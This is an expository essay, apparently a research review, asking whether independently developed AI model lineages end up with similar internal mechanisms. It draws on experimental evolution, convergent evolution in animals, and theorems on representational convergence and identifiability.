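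For AI lineages, performance on the tasks a laboratory trains and tests for corresponds to fitness. Much of a model's internals is probably closer to cell size, because laboratories rarely select a model for how it arranges its representations. Two models could therefore become equally good at programming while keeping different arrangements from their earlier histories. But a trait can also change in parallel without direct selection. All twelve of Lenski's populations evolved larger cells on glucose, although nobody selected the bacteria for size. Internals that strongly affect performance could likewise converge.

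### How deep a history can selection erase?

Travisano and colleagues suspected that their result depended on the short time the founders had spent apart. They wrote that after a much longer separation, the footprint of history might become "too deep to be obscured even by intense selection". Testing this with bacteria would take decades, so researchers turned to digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time.

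Wagenaar and Adami applied the design to digital organisms in 2004. They found that history mattered more when the old and new environments were similar, and adaptation mattered more when the environments were different. Bundy and colleagues later also varied how long the populations had evolved in the old environment. They started ten populations from one program that could copy itself but do nothing else useful. Programs copied themselves faster if they could perform any of 38 logic functions, such as comparing two inputs and reporting whether both are 1. The populations evolved under identical conditions for an average of about 66,000 generations, yet their fitness increasingly diverged.

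The researchers took the most common program from each population early on, one-fifth of the way through, and at the end. In the second phase, each of these 30 programs founded ten populations in each of two new environments, making 600 populations in all. One environment rewarded the original 38 functions and 38 new ones, while the other rewarded only the new ones.

When the environment rewarded only new functions, adaptation far outweighed history, even in the populations with the deepest history. When it also rewarded the old functions, history was as important as adaptation in these populations, probably because functions a founder already performed still earned rewards, so an early lead could persist. Program length, which was under weak selection, depended mostly on history and chance in both environments.

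AI development is probably closer to the environment that rewarded both old and new functions, because a new model still has to write code and answer questions as its predecessor did, as well as do other things. Old differences between lineages might therefore last longer than the maltose experiment suggests. However, the digital result concerns how well the programs performed, not whether two programs that performed the same function used the same instructions.

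Experiments with wild bacteria start from much older differences. *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* (2022) reports an experiment with four natural strains of E. coli. Researchers used an unaltered version of each strain and three versions that each had a different beneficial mutation from an earlier experiment. They evolved three replicates of each of the 16 versions in four environments for 2,000 generations. The strain represented deep history, and the added mutation represented shallow history. Both affected final fitness, but only the effects of shallow history followed a predictable pattern.

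In their survey, Blount and colleagues describe two closely related genotypes of a virus that differed greatly in how much further they could adapt, because their earlier evolution had left them in different parts of the adaptive landscape. They conclude that selection becomes less able to make populations converge the longer they have evolved apart and the more their earlier environments differed. Comparisons of wild species suggest the same. If this also holds for AI, lineages would be most likely to converge while they are still young and their laboratories train them on similar data.

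### Predictable fitness from unpredictable mutations

Yeast experiments show that fitness can converge while the underlying genetic changes do not. In *Global Epistasis Makes Adaptation Predictable Despite Sequence-Level Stochasticity* (2014), Kryazhimskiy, Rice and colleagues evolved replicate populations from 64 closely related founders with different initial fitness. The founders' descendants improved at very different rates. Initial fitness was the main predictor of these rates, with descendants of less fit founders improving faster.

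The researchers then sequenced 104 of the evolved clones. A founder's fitness helped to predict how much its descendants would improve, but its genotype had no detectable influence on which mutations they acquired.

To find out why, the researchers put the same mutations into yeast strains with different genetic backgrounds. Beneficial mutations consistently helped less in fitter strains, a pattern called diminishing-returns epistasis. This held even for mutations in unrelated biological processes, which seemed to affect each other only through their combined effect on fitness.

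A simple invented rule shows how diminishing returns produce convergence. Say that every beneficial mutation closes a fifth of the gap between a population's current fitness and 100. A population that starts at 50 gains 10 from its first mutation, while one that starts at 80 gains only 4. After n mutations each, the difference between them is

30 × 0.8ⁿ

which is about 10 after five mutations and about 3 after ten. The formula does not contain the identity of the mutations, so the two populations approach each other even if they have no mutation in common. Real populations need not have a ceiling like the 100 in this example. In Lenski's flasks, fitness has continued to rise ever more slowly, with no sign of a limit through 60,000 generations.

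*Global epistasis emerges from a generic model of a complex trait* offers an explanation for why diminishing returns are so common. In its model, many genes affect fitness and interact in many small, irregular ways. The sum of these interactions produces diminishing returns, without any special mechanism to slow down fitter populations. If AI systems also have many interdependent parts that all affect performance, different AI laboratories could see similar improvement curves for the same reason. Similar curves would then be weak evidence that the laboratories had made the same changes.

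The yeast founders were close relatives, but a similar separation appears among more distantly related strains. *Experimental Evolution Reveals Unifying Systems-Level Adaptations but Diversity in Driving Genotypes* (2022) reports an experiment that evolved six genetically different strains of E. coli for rapid growth, with three replicates of each. The researchers measured mutations, gene activity and the flow of carbon through the cells. The strains came to share adaptations in how the cell works as a whole, although different mutations had produced them. These adaptations bear more directly on the question of internals than fitness does, because gene activity and carbon flow lie between the genome and the growth rate.

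Differences that have no effect in one environment can matter in another. Lenski's populations have similar fitness on glucose but vary considerably on other foods, and Blount and colleagues report the same pattern in other experiments. Two AI models that score equally on the tasks used to develop them could likewise behave differently on other tasks.

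## Same function, different machinery in natural evolution

Laboratory experiments on evolution last decades at most, whereas many wild species have evolved apart for hundreds of millions of years. Some of these species have independently evolved similar features instead of inheriting them from a common ancestor, which is called convergent evolution. Birds, bats and insects all fly, and sharks, tunas and dolphins all have streamlined bodies. To learn about AI internals from such cases, we need to know whether species that do the same thing also do it with the same parts.

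### Convergent and parallel evolution

Lineages sometimes evolve the same feature because they inherited the same machinery for producing it, which biologists often call parallel evolution. *Convergence, Adaptation, and Constraint* (Losos 2011) gives the example of salamanders, whose number of toes depends partly on how many cells the embryo's limb bud contains. Species that evolved smaller bodies or larger cells had fewer cells in the bud, and many of them independently went from five toes to four. Four toes need not have been useful to any of them. They all grew limbs in the same way, so similar changes in body or cell size had the same side effect.

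Losos counts parallel evolution as a kind of convergent evolution, because each species still changed separately. But in parallel evolution, the similarity depends on the common ancestor as well as the environment. Similarly, if two companies' models separately develop the same mechanism, it may be because both are Transformers and Transformers learn it easily. A model with another architecture might solve the problem differently.

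### How many good solutions are there?

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris is a leading advocate of the view that evolution is predictable. On this view, only a few designs work well, so natural selection repeatedly produces them and largely erases the effects of historical accidents, according to Natural History magazine. Every case of convergent evolution would then be a natural replay of Gould's tape of life. In a 2002 *New Scientist* article quoted by The Great Story, Conway Morris wrote that rerunning the tape "is not hypothetical; it's happening all around us".

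In *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, Powell and Mariscal (2015) agree that some cases of convergence work as natural experiments, but object to treating all cases as equally good evidence. Gould thought that early accidents decided which animal body plans survived, and that each body plan then restricted what its descendants could become. If he was right, related species should keep evolving the same features, as the salamanders did, so such cases don't count against him. Similarities between very distant groups might. *Reading the Book of Life* likewise criticises Conway Morris for not separating similarities caused by external constraints from those caused by internal ones.

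An outcome can also be reliable only within a restricted environment. Powell and Mariscal argue that something that evolves predictably, but only under extremely rare conditions, would still be missing from most possible histories of life. Similarly, AI laboratories that use much the same training text and chips might reliably produce similar models, but only while they share those conditions.

Losos argues that natural selection often makes species in similar environments similar, but that species can also become similar by chance and can respond to the same pressure in different ways. For example, woodpeckers and aye-ayes (a kind of lemur) both extract beetle larvae from wood. Woodpeckers use their beaks because birds have no fingers to lengthen, while aye-ayes, which are primates and have no beaks, use a very long finger.

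The disagreement is therefore partly about how many designs can do a job and how many of those a lineage can reach from its starting point. Researchers can work this out for simple mechanical systems.

### Many-to-one mapping: the jaws of wrasses

A jaw is a lever. The muscle pulls at one distance from the joint and the teeth bite at another, and the ratio of the first distance to the second is the lever's mechanical advantage. The force of the bite is

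output force = muscle force × mechanical advantage

An animal with a strong muscle and a weak lever can bite as hard as one with a weak muscle and a strong lever. *Functional Versus Morphological Diversity in Macroevolution* (Wainwright, 2007) gives the example of a muscle force of 8 with a mechanical advantage of 0.5, which produces the same output, 4, as a muscle force of 4 with a mechanical advantage of 1. This is many-to-one mapping, in which many forms have the same function. Wainwright expects it in any property that depends on three or more parts, which includes most properties that matter to an animal.

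The best-known example comes from wrasses, a family of reef fishes. Their jaws contain a loop of four rigid links joined by hinges. In *Theoretical and Empirical Diversity of Anterior Jaw Functional Feeding Morphology*, Hulsey, Wainwright and Grubich identify the links as the lower jaw, the maxilla (a bone of the upper jaw), the nasal bone and the suspensorium, which connects the jaws to the skull. When the lower jaw rotates, the maxilla has to rotate too. Maxillary KT is the number of degrees the maxilla turns for each degree of lower-jaw rotation.

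Many different combinations of link lengths give the same KT. In *Many-to-One Mapping of Form to Function*, Wainwright, Alfaro and colleagues (2005) simulated jaws evolving along family trees of 500 species and found that diversity in shape was only loosely related to diversity in KT (R² = 0.25). Among real wrasses, several species have a maxillary KT of 0.8 but differ in nasal KT, a second mechanical property of the same linkage.

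Wainwright and colleagues also tested whether selection for the same function makes forms converge. They simulated selection that pushed three differently shaped jaws towards the same mechanical result. The jaws evolved similar shapes only when their starting shapes were similar.

### Developmental system drift: how worms make a vulva

Many-to-one mapping also allows the machinery behind a trait to change while the trait stays the same. In 2001, the biologists True and Haag used the name "developmental system drift" for one form of this, in which related species keep a trait from their common ancestor but come to produce it with different genes or different interactions between genes.

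The worms *C. elegans* and *P. pacificus* both lay eggs through an organ called the vulva. *What do rescue experiments with heterologous proteins tell us and what not?* reports that the vulva develops from the same three cells in both species, after a signal from essentially the same source. But *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics* reports that the two species, whose lineages separated 250 million years ago, use different chains of molecules for this signal, the EGF/RAS pathway in *C. elegans* and the Wnt pathway in *P. pacificus*.

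Disabling a gene can reveal more differences. Without the gene *lin-39*, neither species forms a vulva. In *C. elegans*, the cells that would have formed it fuse instead, whereas in *P. pacificus* they die. *Understanding developmental system drift* (McColgan and DiFrisco, 2024) treats such experiments as close to a gold standard for detecting drift. The causal tests described earlier for neural networks work on the same principle.

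McColgan and DiFrisco describe two ways drift can happen. An ancestor might have two mechanisms that can each produce a trait alone, and one descendant might lose the first while another loses the second. Alternatively, a gene might affect two traits. If selection alters the gene to change one trait, the alteration disturbs the other, and further mutations then restore the disturbed trait by a new route.

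Teeth may show how a change in one part can disturb another. Mice and hamsters differ much less in their lower molars than in their upper ones, but *Comparative transcriptomics in serial organs uncovers early and pan-organ developmental changes* (2025) found that the activity of more genes over the course of development had diverged between the species in the lower molar (21.4%) than in the upper (17.5%). The lower molar's development had changed along with the upper molar's, with little effect on its final shape.

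Nobody knows how common drift is. McColgan and DiFrisco review an experiment that disabled 1,333 matching genes in *C. elegans* and a close relative. Of these, 91 (about 7%) had very probably changed their function, so most of the machinery had stayed the same. *System drift in the evolution of plant meristem development* (van der Jagt, Oud and Vroomans, 2026) simulated the evolution of the genes that control a plant's stem cells. Some interactions between genes stayed essential for thousands of generations, but even these could later be lost through changes elsewhere in the network.

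Drift could matter within a single AI lineage. Training for some other ability might disrupt the mechanism a model uses to refuse dangerous requests, and later training might restore the behaviour through a different mechanism. Behavioural tests would find no difference between the new model and its predecessor, but a probe built for the old mechanism might stop working.

### The eyes of octopuses and vertebrates

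Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes independently. In both, a lens focuses an image onto a retina, a sheet of light-sensitive cells.

Vertebrate and octopus retinas are built differently. A vertebrate's retina grows out of the embryo's brain, while an octopus's forms from the outer layer of the embryo's head. In vertebrates, nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap, which causes a blind spot. In octopuses, the fibres leave from the back, so there is no blind spot. The light-sensitive cells also belong to different types, and light makes the voltage across their membranes more negative in vertebrates but less negative in octopuses.

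Some of the molecular parts are much older than either eye. Both animals detect light with proteins called opsins and use versions of the gene *Pax6* to build their eyes. They inherited these from a common ancestor that had no camera eye. The similarity in overall layout is therefore convergent, while the molecular similarity is partly inherited, and the eyes differ clearly at the levels in between.

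### The brains of birds and mammals

Brains are a closer comparison for AI because they also process information. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago. Mammals have a neocortex, the outermost part of the brain, with six layers of neurons. Birds have clusters of neurons instead, many of them in a structure called the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR). Yet ravens plan for the future and crows use tools, as some mammals do.

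Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes a decades-long dispute over whether the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR) in birds and the neocortex in mammals share an evolutionary origin. In the 1960s, Harvey Karten found circuits in the DVR that resembled those of the neocortex and concluded that birds and mammals had inherited them from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later found that the two structures grow from different regions of the embryo and concluded that they had evolved independently.

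The circuits have three main stages. Input neurons receive sensory signals from the thalamus, a relay deeper in the brain, and connect to integrator neurons. The integrator neurons connect to output neurons, which send signals to other parts of the brain. In February 2025, *Science* published three studies that compared the cells in these circuits.

Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, marked neurons in chick embryos as they formed and recorded where they ended up. The input neurons form first in the chick's DVR, but in the mouse's neocortex they form after the output neurons and before the integrators. Birds have a second set of sensory circuits in the hyperpallium, which grows from the same embryonic region as the neocortex, but the order of formation there did not match the mouse's either.

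The researchers then grouped early-forming neurons from both animals by which genes were active in them. In four of the six groups of excitatory neurons, which activate other neurons, more than 85% of the cells came from one species. Neither species made up that large a share of any of the four groups of inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons.

The other studies found a similar pattern. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the team's *Science* paper, analysed 91,829 cells from adult chickens. Nearly every type of inhibitory neuron had a clear counterpart in mice. The excitatory neurons were similar in the hippocampus but had diverged substantially in most other regions. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*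 (2025) compared the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in birds and mammals. These were very similar in inhibitory neurons but less consistently so in excitatory ones. "You can build the same circuits from different cell types," Zaremba told Quanta Magazine.

The circuits' wiring differs too. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness* points out that integrator neurons in birds send more feedback to the other two stations. Input neurons in the DVR also connect directly to the striatum, a region involved in choosing movements.

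Researchers still disagree about whether the circuits evolved independently. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues assume that if birds and mammals had inherited a circuit, they would also have inherited the way it develops. But development can drift, and McColgan and DiFrisco note that an inherited structure can come to grow from different parts of the embryo. Whether the circuits converged from separate origins or drifted apart from a common one, birds and mammals now have similar circuits that contain different excitatory cells.

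Birds and mammals also began with much in common, including most of their inhibitory neurons, so part of the similarity between their circuits may come from this shared starting point, as in parallel evolution. Neuroscientist Maria Tosches told Quanta Magazine that there may be only a few ways to build an intelligent brain "at least within vertebrates". Octopuses solve puzzles and unscrew jar lids with brain structures that look nothing like those of vertebrates.

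### From shared function to shared machinery

These cases bear on a tempting argument about AI lineages:

1. Two systems perform the same function.
2. Their environment limits how a system can perform that function.
3. Therefore, the two systems have the same machinery.

Both premises are true of octopus and vertebrate eyes, since both form images and the laws of optics rule out most ways of doing so. The conclusion is true of the eyes' general layout but false of their light-sensitive cells. It doesn't follow from the premises because an environment can rule out every design that fails and still leave many that work. The argument also needs the premise that all the workable designs the two lineages can reach are alike at the level we are comparing.

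Adding requirements can make this premise true. If a jaw only has to bite with a force of 4, many combinations of muscle and lever will work. If the teeth must also move twice as far as the point where the muscle pulls, the mechanical advantage must be 0.5 and the muscle force must be 8, so only the jaw's overall size is free to vary. As a rough rule, a system with n adjustable quantities and k independent requirements has n − k quantities left free. A few benchmark scores would therefore leave almost all of a large AI model's weights free. Predicting vast amounts of varied text constrains the weights far more, though it may still not be enough to fix the internals.

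Extreme demands can have the same effect. Suppose muscle force cannot exceed 8 and mechanical advantage cannot exceed 1. Many combinations of the two give an output of 4, but only one gives 8. *Ubiquity of many-to-one mapping in functional traits* found in simulations that far fewer forms produce extreme values of a function than moderate ones. If the same is true of neural networks, companies competing to build the most capable model would have fewer designs to choose from than companies content with moderate performance.

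Laboratories that start with similar architectures and data are also more likely to end up with similar mechanisms, even if other mechanisms would work equally well. A similar starting point had the same effect on the simulated wrasse jaws.

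## Arguments that capable systems must share internal structure

Similar performance would imply similar internals if all the workable designs that two lineages could reach were alike. Several researchers have given reasons to think this is true of capable AI systems, in the form of theorems and informal arguments about training. The theorems' relevance to AI lineages depends on how closely real models meet their assumptions and what kind of similarity the theorems establish.

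### Three pressures towards one representation

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is that neural networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and sentences are like the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks come to represent the world that casts them. Huh and colleagues reported growing similarity between trained models and looked for its cause in the training process, which searches for

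f* = the f in F that minimises [average loss(f) + R(f)]

Here F is the set of functions that the network can compute, the loss is its error on the training data, and R is a penalty on complexity. Each part of the formula contributes a premise:

1. Every task rules out some representations, so a model that has to do more tasks has fewer to choose from.
2. A larger model can compute more functions, so training is more likely to reach the best representation.
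3. If several representations fit the data, training prefers simple ones, and this preference is stronger in larger models.
4. Therefore, as models grow and take on more tasks, their representations converge.

The first premise is plausible for language models, because predicting text involves many tasks that take different knowledge, such as continuing a recipe and continuing a proof. But having fewer representations to choose from doesn't make the remaining ones alike. The second premise assumes that there is one best representation, whereas the linear networks that Braun and colleagues analysed had infinitely many equally good ones.

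The argument therefore depends mostly on the preference for simplicity. Braun and colleagues provide some evidence for this preference, having found that robustness to noise in the weights removes the arbitrary solutions. But which solution is simplest depends partly on the architecture. A Transformer can retrieve a name directly from a thousand words back, while a network that keeps only a running summary has to hold the name in that summary until it is needed. Huh and colleagues expect large models to approach the same optimum even if their architectures differ. This doesn't follow from each architecture tending toward whatever is simple for it, so it requires a further assumption.

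The argument is also limited to systems that do many tasks. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common.

### A result about co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which they can calculate where the convergence ends. This world is a sequence of separate events, and each event produces an observation, such as an image or a word. The learner is a contrastive one, meaning that it learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. If the world is smooth enough and the learner has enough data, the best possible representation f satisfies

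f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + c

where P(a) is how often a occurs overall, P(a | b) is how often it occurs near b, and c is a constant. The logarithm is called the pointwise mutual information of a and b.

Suppose "Paris" and "London" each make up one word in 1,000 overall, but near "Lyon", "Paris" makes up four in 1,000 and "London" one in 2,000. The logarithm of the ratio between the nearby and overall frequencies is then log 4 ≈ 1.39 for Paris and Lyon, and log 0.5 ≈ −0.69 for London and Lyon. Any two learners that reach the optimum on these data must reproduce both numbers, apart from the constant. The constant cancels out of the distances between words, so the two representations can differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift. Their linear CKA is therefore 1.

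The result extends from words to images if every event has exactly one observation of each kind and no two events share an observation. Words and images then have the same co-occurrence statistics, because both match those of the underlying events. Huh and colleagues tested this on colours. Representations based on the co-occurrence of colours in photographs and of colour words in text both roughly matched how similar people perceive the colours to be.

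Real observations lose information, though. No photograph shows "I believe in the freedom of speech", and no sentence conveys everything a person sees during a total solar eclipse. Huh and colleagues suggest that the information two kinds of input share limits how similar their representations can become. Language models also usually predict the next word instead of sorting pairs, so the formula doesn't apply to them directly, although there is evidence that predictive learners learn co-occurrence too.

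A 2026 reply, *Reality and Practice*, accepts the mathematics and the observed convergence but rejects the reference to Plato. The formula contains only co-occurrence statistics of the data. Drawing on Wittgenstein's later philosophy, the reply holds that words and images go together because of what people do with them, within physical limits, and that these practices change. Models would then be converging on a snapshot of human practice. Laboratories developing separate AI lineages would share these statistics only while their data are similar, even though they share one reality. If one laboratory's private records mentioned Paris near Lyon no more often than elsewhere, the first logarithm in the example would be 0 instead of 1.39, and its learner would have a different target representation.

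*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) objects that similarity between models doesn't establish what their representations are about. In a problem the paper takes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, an internal state becomes active when a system sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in bad light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it might correctly represent "dog or badly lit horse". Finding the same pattern of activity in a second system wouldn't settle which. One influential answer in philosophy is that a state's content depends on its function, including how later parts of the system use it. The paper therefore recommends studying what a network does with its representations, as causal tests do.

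### Theorems about models with equal outputs

A more precise argument starts from the last step of a language model. The model has a vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns the text so far, x, into a final list of activations f(x), and it has a vector g(y) for every token y. The probability that y comes next is

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Identifiability theorems describe how far a model's outputs determine its representations. For models of this form, the argument is:

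1. Two models both compute their outputs with this formula, over the same tokens and with vectors of the same length M.
2. In at least one of them, the vectors f(x) extend in all M dimensions, and so do the differences between token vectors. This is called the diversity condition.
3. The two models give every token the same probability after every text.
4. Therefore, there is an invertible matrix A such that f(x) = A f′(x) for every text x, where f′ belongs to the second model.

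The proof is short. Pick a reference token y₀ and divide p(y | x) by p(y₀ | x). The sum in the denominator cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

By the third premise, the left side is the same for both models, so the right side is too. We can choose M tokens whose differences from y₀ are linearly independent and make these differences the columns of a matrix L. The same tokens give a matrix L′ for the second model. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), so A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ.

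If a linear probe with weights w detects "in France" in the first model, a probe with weights Aᵀw gives the same score on the second. This holds whatever architecture the layers that produce f(x) have. The diversity condition is easy to meet, because GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and vectors of at most a few thousand numbers. But A can stretch the space as well as rotate it, so the two models could still have a low CKA and different nearest neighbours.

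*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the diversity condition and allows vectors of different lengths. If two models have equal outputs, only the parts of their representations that affect the output must then match, up to a linear map. The rest can differ freely, like the large unused number in network D above.

In practice, two separately trained models almost never give exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, asked whether nearly equal outputs are enough. They measured the difference between outputs with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

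KL = Σ p(y | x) log [p(y | x) / p′(y | x)]

averaged over texts. It is zero only if the outputs are equal, and ordinary training on next-token prediction in effect minimises the KL divergence from the data. Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can have a KL divergence as close to zero as we like without their representations being anywhere near linearly related.

The KL divergence multiplies each disagreement by the token's probability, so disagreements about very unlikely tokens add little to it. Suppose two models give "Paris" a probability of about 99.99% after "The capital of France is". The first gives "Lyon" one chance in 10,000 and "banana" one in 10 billion, and the second swaps these probabilities. The KL divergence is about 0.0014. But the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "Lyon" to that of "banana" is 13.8 in the first model and −13.8 in the second. By the formula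 above, this logarithm equals f(x)·(g(Lyon) − g(banana)), so the models must arrange their vectors differently.

The proof uses the same weakness. It takes a model that is confident about every input and rearranges which labels lie next to each other, moving the inputs along with their labels. Lengthening the label vectors then makes both versions more confident. In simulations, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence between them from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates two representations perfectly, never rose above 0.001.

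Ordinary training can have a similar effect. Nielsen and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice, with two-dimensional representations. The cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships in one version and between cars and horses in the other. The two had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but a correlation of only 0.55. However, their KL divergence was about 1.1, so they performed about equally well without giving nearly equal outputs. In another experiment with artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations, which fits the premise that larger models are more likely to converge.

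A stricter measure of closeness restores the guarantee. The scores f(x)·g(y), before the formula turns them into probabilities, are called logits. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, prove that if two models have similar logits, their final representations are close to linearly related. A small KL divergence guarantees similar logits only if no token has a tiny probability. If τ is the smallest probability that either model gives any token, the squared distance between the logits is at most

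[4(log τ)² / τ] × KL

With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor in brackets is at least 23 million. The bound is therefore useful only if the KL divergence is extremely small.

The same paper tests distillation, where a student model learns to copy a teacher's outputs. The teachers had learned to recognise 33 classes of bird and attributes such as the colour of the crest. Students that minimised the KL divergence recognised the birds at least as well as their teachers, but linear classifiers could read the attributes from these students' representations only slightly better than chance (about 3%). Students that copied the logits kept much more of this information. So even direct copying can preserve behaviour while losing features that a probe would need.

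All these theorems are about the final representation. Extending them to earlier layers is an open problem, according to the 2025 paper. Two models could produce the same final vector for a question about Lyon even if one worked out the country first and the other had memorised the answer.

### Natural latents

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth has developed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that the structure of the world leads many kinds of mind to use roughly the same concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about when one agent's concepts must be translatable into another's.

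A latent is something that an agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. Take two well-separated regions of a gas that has settled to one temperature. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of the molecules in each region. A latent Λ is natural over X₁ and X₂ if it satisfies two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know Λ, learning X₁ tells us nothing more about X₂.
- Redundancy: we can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

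Temperature very nearly satisfies both. We can measure it from either region, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing about the details of one region from the details of the other.

Now suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, each build a model of the gas.

1. They divide what they observe into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂, and give the same probabilities to everything that could happen in them.
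2. Bob's latent Λ_B satisfies mediation.
3. Alice's latent Λ_A satisfies both mediation and redundancy.
4. Therefore, Bob's latent determines Alice's.

The idea is that Λ_B must carry everything the two regions have in common. Each region reveals Λ_A by itself, so Λ_A is one of the things they have in common. If the conditions hold only approximately, then

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

where H is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about Λ_A once we know Λ_B. The terms ε_med and ε_red measure how far Bob's latent falls short of mediation and Alice's of redundancy.

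Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, then repeats this. The majority result is nearly redundant, because seeing the second batch leaves on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. The coin's bias satisfies mediation exactly, so the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the majority result to within about 0.12 bits.

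They also prove that no other kind of latent comes with this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₂ adds no information about X₁ once we know X₁. For Alice's latent to be translatable even then, X₁ alone must determine it. The same reasoning applies to X₂, so her latent must be redundant.

The argument is most likely to fail on Alice's side, because natural latents do not always exist, even approximately. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be determined perfectly from either part and the two parts are otherwise independent. This may be a fair description of temperature, but nobody has shown that it holds for concepts such as honesty or a good research idea. Wentworth and Lorell expect, from intuition rather than proof, that many systems will use natural latents where they exist, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that connects the two parts.

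The theorem guarantees that some function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, but that function may be complicated and hard to find. For example, no linear probe for "capital" works on Network C above, yet H is zero because the product of a city's two numbers is positive for capitals and negative for other cities.

### World models and rational decisions

Agents choose actions as well as making predictions, and there are theorems about what a capable agent must know. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities. These are the probabilities P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Their argument is:

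1. The environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another. The agent can see the current state, and the transition probabilities never change.
2. For every goal in a broad class, each made up of as many as n steps in sequence, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.
3. Therefore, the agent's choices alone are enough to reconstruct every transition probability to within a known error.

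The reconstruction works by giving the agent choices between two goals. Imagine a robot that will push a stiff door ten times. It can aim for the door to open more than r times or at most r times, and its first action commits it to one of these. If the door opens on 70% of pushes, a capable robot will aim for "more than r" while r is 6 or less and switch when r reaches 7. An observer who sees where it switches can infer that the probability is about 0.7. Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate P̂ is limited by

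|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 if n is 51 and about 0.033 if n is 501. An agent that handles longer goals must therefore contain more accurate information about its environment. Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even if nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its choices.

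Real agents do not meet the second premise, because they fail some goals completely. Every agent that Richens and colleagues trained in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions did so, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The first premise is also far from the situation in an AI laboratory, where an agent sees only part of what is going on. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the claim to such settings.

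If two lineages both produce agents of this kind, the world models reconstructed from them must be similar, since both are close to the truth. But the method reconstructs each model only from the agent's choices. Two agents that always make the same choices therefore give the same model, even if one plans with an internal map and the other looks up each action in an enormous table. Such a table is unrealistic, since even ten-step sequences of 20 states number about 10 trillion. A real network has to compress the information somehow, but the theorem doesn't limit how.

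The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made a broader claim about self-improving systems in 2008. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A system with inconsistent preferences wastes resources. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it will pay for each exchange and end up where it started.
2. A system that can change itself has a reason to remove such inconsistencies.
3. Therefore, self-improving systems approach rational decision-making, which means choosing the action a with the highest expected utility, Σ P(s′ | a) U(s′).

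Here the sum runs over possible outcomes s′, and U(s′) is how much the system values each one. The second premise assumes that a system can find its own inconsistencies and that fixing them is worthwhile. Richens and colleagues note that current agents do not satisfy the strict rationality assumptions behind such theories.

Even if Omohundro is right, his conclusion is only about the choices a system makes. A theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage shows that an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, but the agent need not contain anything that stores a utility function or calculates expected utility. Richens and colleagues point out that an observer can fit a utility function and a world model even to an agent that acts at random. Two fully rational lineages could also value different things, and their choices would then differ.

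### What a new architecture, private data or a different objective would change

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, propose a formula that separates what models should share from what they need not. They write the representation of an object X as

f(X) = A(Z(X) ⊙ M(X)) + noise

Z(X) is a list of ones and zeros that records which attributes X has. M(X) contains the strength of each attribute, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and the columns of A are the attributes' directions, like the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder. Only Z is the same in every model. If the directions barely overlap and the noise is small, models will mostly agree on which objects are close neighbours but may disagree on the overall geometry. The formula assumes that all models use the same list of attributes. *An Introduction to World Models for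 Generalist Agents* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this, noting that models may represent different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction, depending on what is useful to them.

A new architecture would change A and M. It would most directly weaken the argument from simplicity, because different solutions would become simple. The identifiability theorem would still apply if the hidden layers changed, but not if the model stopped choosing tokens with the dot-product formula. If the vectors had a different length, only the weaker guarantee of Marconato and colleagues would hold. The theorems about natural latents and world models would still apply, because they do not involve architecture.

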